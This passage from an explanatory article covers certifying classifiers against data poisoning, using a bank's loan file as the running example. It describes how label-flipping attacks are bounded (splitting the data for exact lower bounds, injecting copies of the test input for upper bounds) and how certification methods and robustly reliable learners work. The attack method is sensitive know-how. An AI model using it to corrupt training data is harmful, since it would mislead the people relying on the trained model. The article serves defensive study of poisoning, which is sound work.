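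They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They therefore calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add copies of the test input with the wanted label, one more than the number of training examples, and train a classifier. If it gives the test input the wanted label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is the upper bound. This method injects points at the test input to find which honest records prevent the wanted prediction.

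Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1 to 31 per cent of the training labels. For the zeros and fours, the average was about 11 labels. But when Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had identified and retrained, the new classifier predicted the class the attacker wanted only 17 per cent of the time, because training usually found a different linear classifier from the suitable one that existed. On a set of film reviews, the average was 1,758 of 6,920 labels, and retraining produced the wanted class 99 per cent of the time.

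A defender needs the lower bounds, and these were mostly too weak to help. On 11 of the 15 datasets they averaged less than one label. They were more useful for some individual test points. In a set of census records, for example, the bound exceeded 500 labels for 5 per cent of test points.

Even the exact number of label changes would give a guarantee only for a classifier that fits every label. Suppose a linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, and the bank trains by minimising the number of errors. Each label the attacker changes adds an error to the clean classifier and removes one from the classifier the attacker wants. The two classifiers make equally many errors after half the exact number of changes, so in the example with two relabelled zeros, one change would be enough for a tie.

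### Certificates for ordinary training

Some newer methods certify the training procedure that a developer already uses. A certification method is sound if it certifies only predictions that no allowed attack could change, and complete if it certifies all such predictions.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates sound limits on the effect of poisoning, though it may fail to certify some predictions that are safe. It covers attackers who either make small changes to records or change a few records by any amount. It assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its starting parameters, the data and the training settings.

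*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. Mixed-integer programming, which optimizes over variables when some of them must be whole numbers, can be used here to search for the worst attack within the budget. Gupta and colleagues use the same technique in their lower bound, and split the data because the time to solve such problems can grow exponentially.

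### Certifying that a prediction is correct

All these certificates guarantee only that a prediction is stable. A model that always predicts "repaid" would get a perfect certificate for every applicant, including those who will default. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) describes learners, proposed by Balcan and colleagues in 2022, that instead certify correctness. Such a learner gives a label and a number $k$. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class the learner considers and the file contains at most $k$ corrupted records.

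The learner checks every rule in the class that makes at most $k$ mistakes on the file. The true rule must be one of them, since only corrupted records can contradict it. If all these rules give the applicant the same label, that label is correct.

Suppose the true rule is that everyone above some income repays and everyone else defaults. In the bank's file, every borrower earning up to 30,000 defaulted and every borrower earning more than 35,000 repaid. Twelve of those who repaid earned between 35,000 and 50,000. For an applicant earning just over 50,000, any threshold that predicts default contradicts at least those 12 records, so the prediction "repaid" is correct if at most 11 records are corrupt. For an applicant earning 33,000, two thresholds can fit the file perfectly and still disagree, so the learner has to abstain.

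A very flexible class of rules has this problem at almost every test input, because some rule will usually fit all the data and still give the opposite label there. Blum and Saless address this by also measuring how complicated each rule is. For rules based on income, they could count how many times the prediction changes as income rises. A simple threshold changes once, while a rule that also predicts default around 50,000 has to change from default to repayment, back to default, and then to repayment again.

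If many more borrowers above 50,000 also repaid, no rule with fewer than three changes can predict default for this applicant while making at most two mistakes. The learner can then certify "repaid", provided at most two records are corrupt and the true rule changes fewer than three times. The bank has to judge whether these assumptions are reasonable, and the certificate no longer holds if the true rule changes three or more times.

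Balcan and colleagues' general method also requires retraining for each new test input. For some classes of rules, Blum and Saless found faster methods that update earlier calculations instead of starting again.

Both guarantees require that honest records never contradict the true rule. Real loan files break this assumption whenever two borrowers with the same details have different outcomes. The bank could count every such exception as corrupted, but then even an honest file might contain far more corrupted records than a certificate allows.
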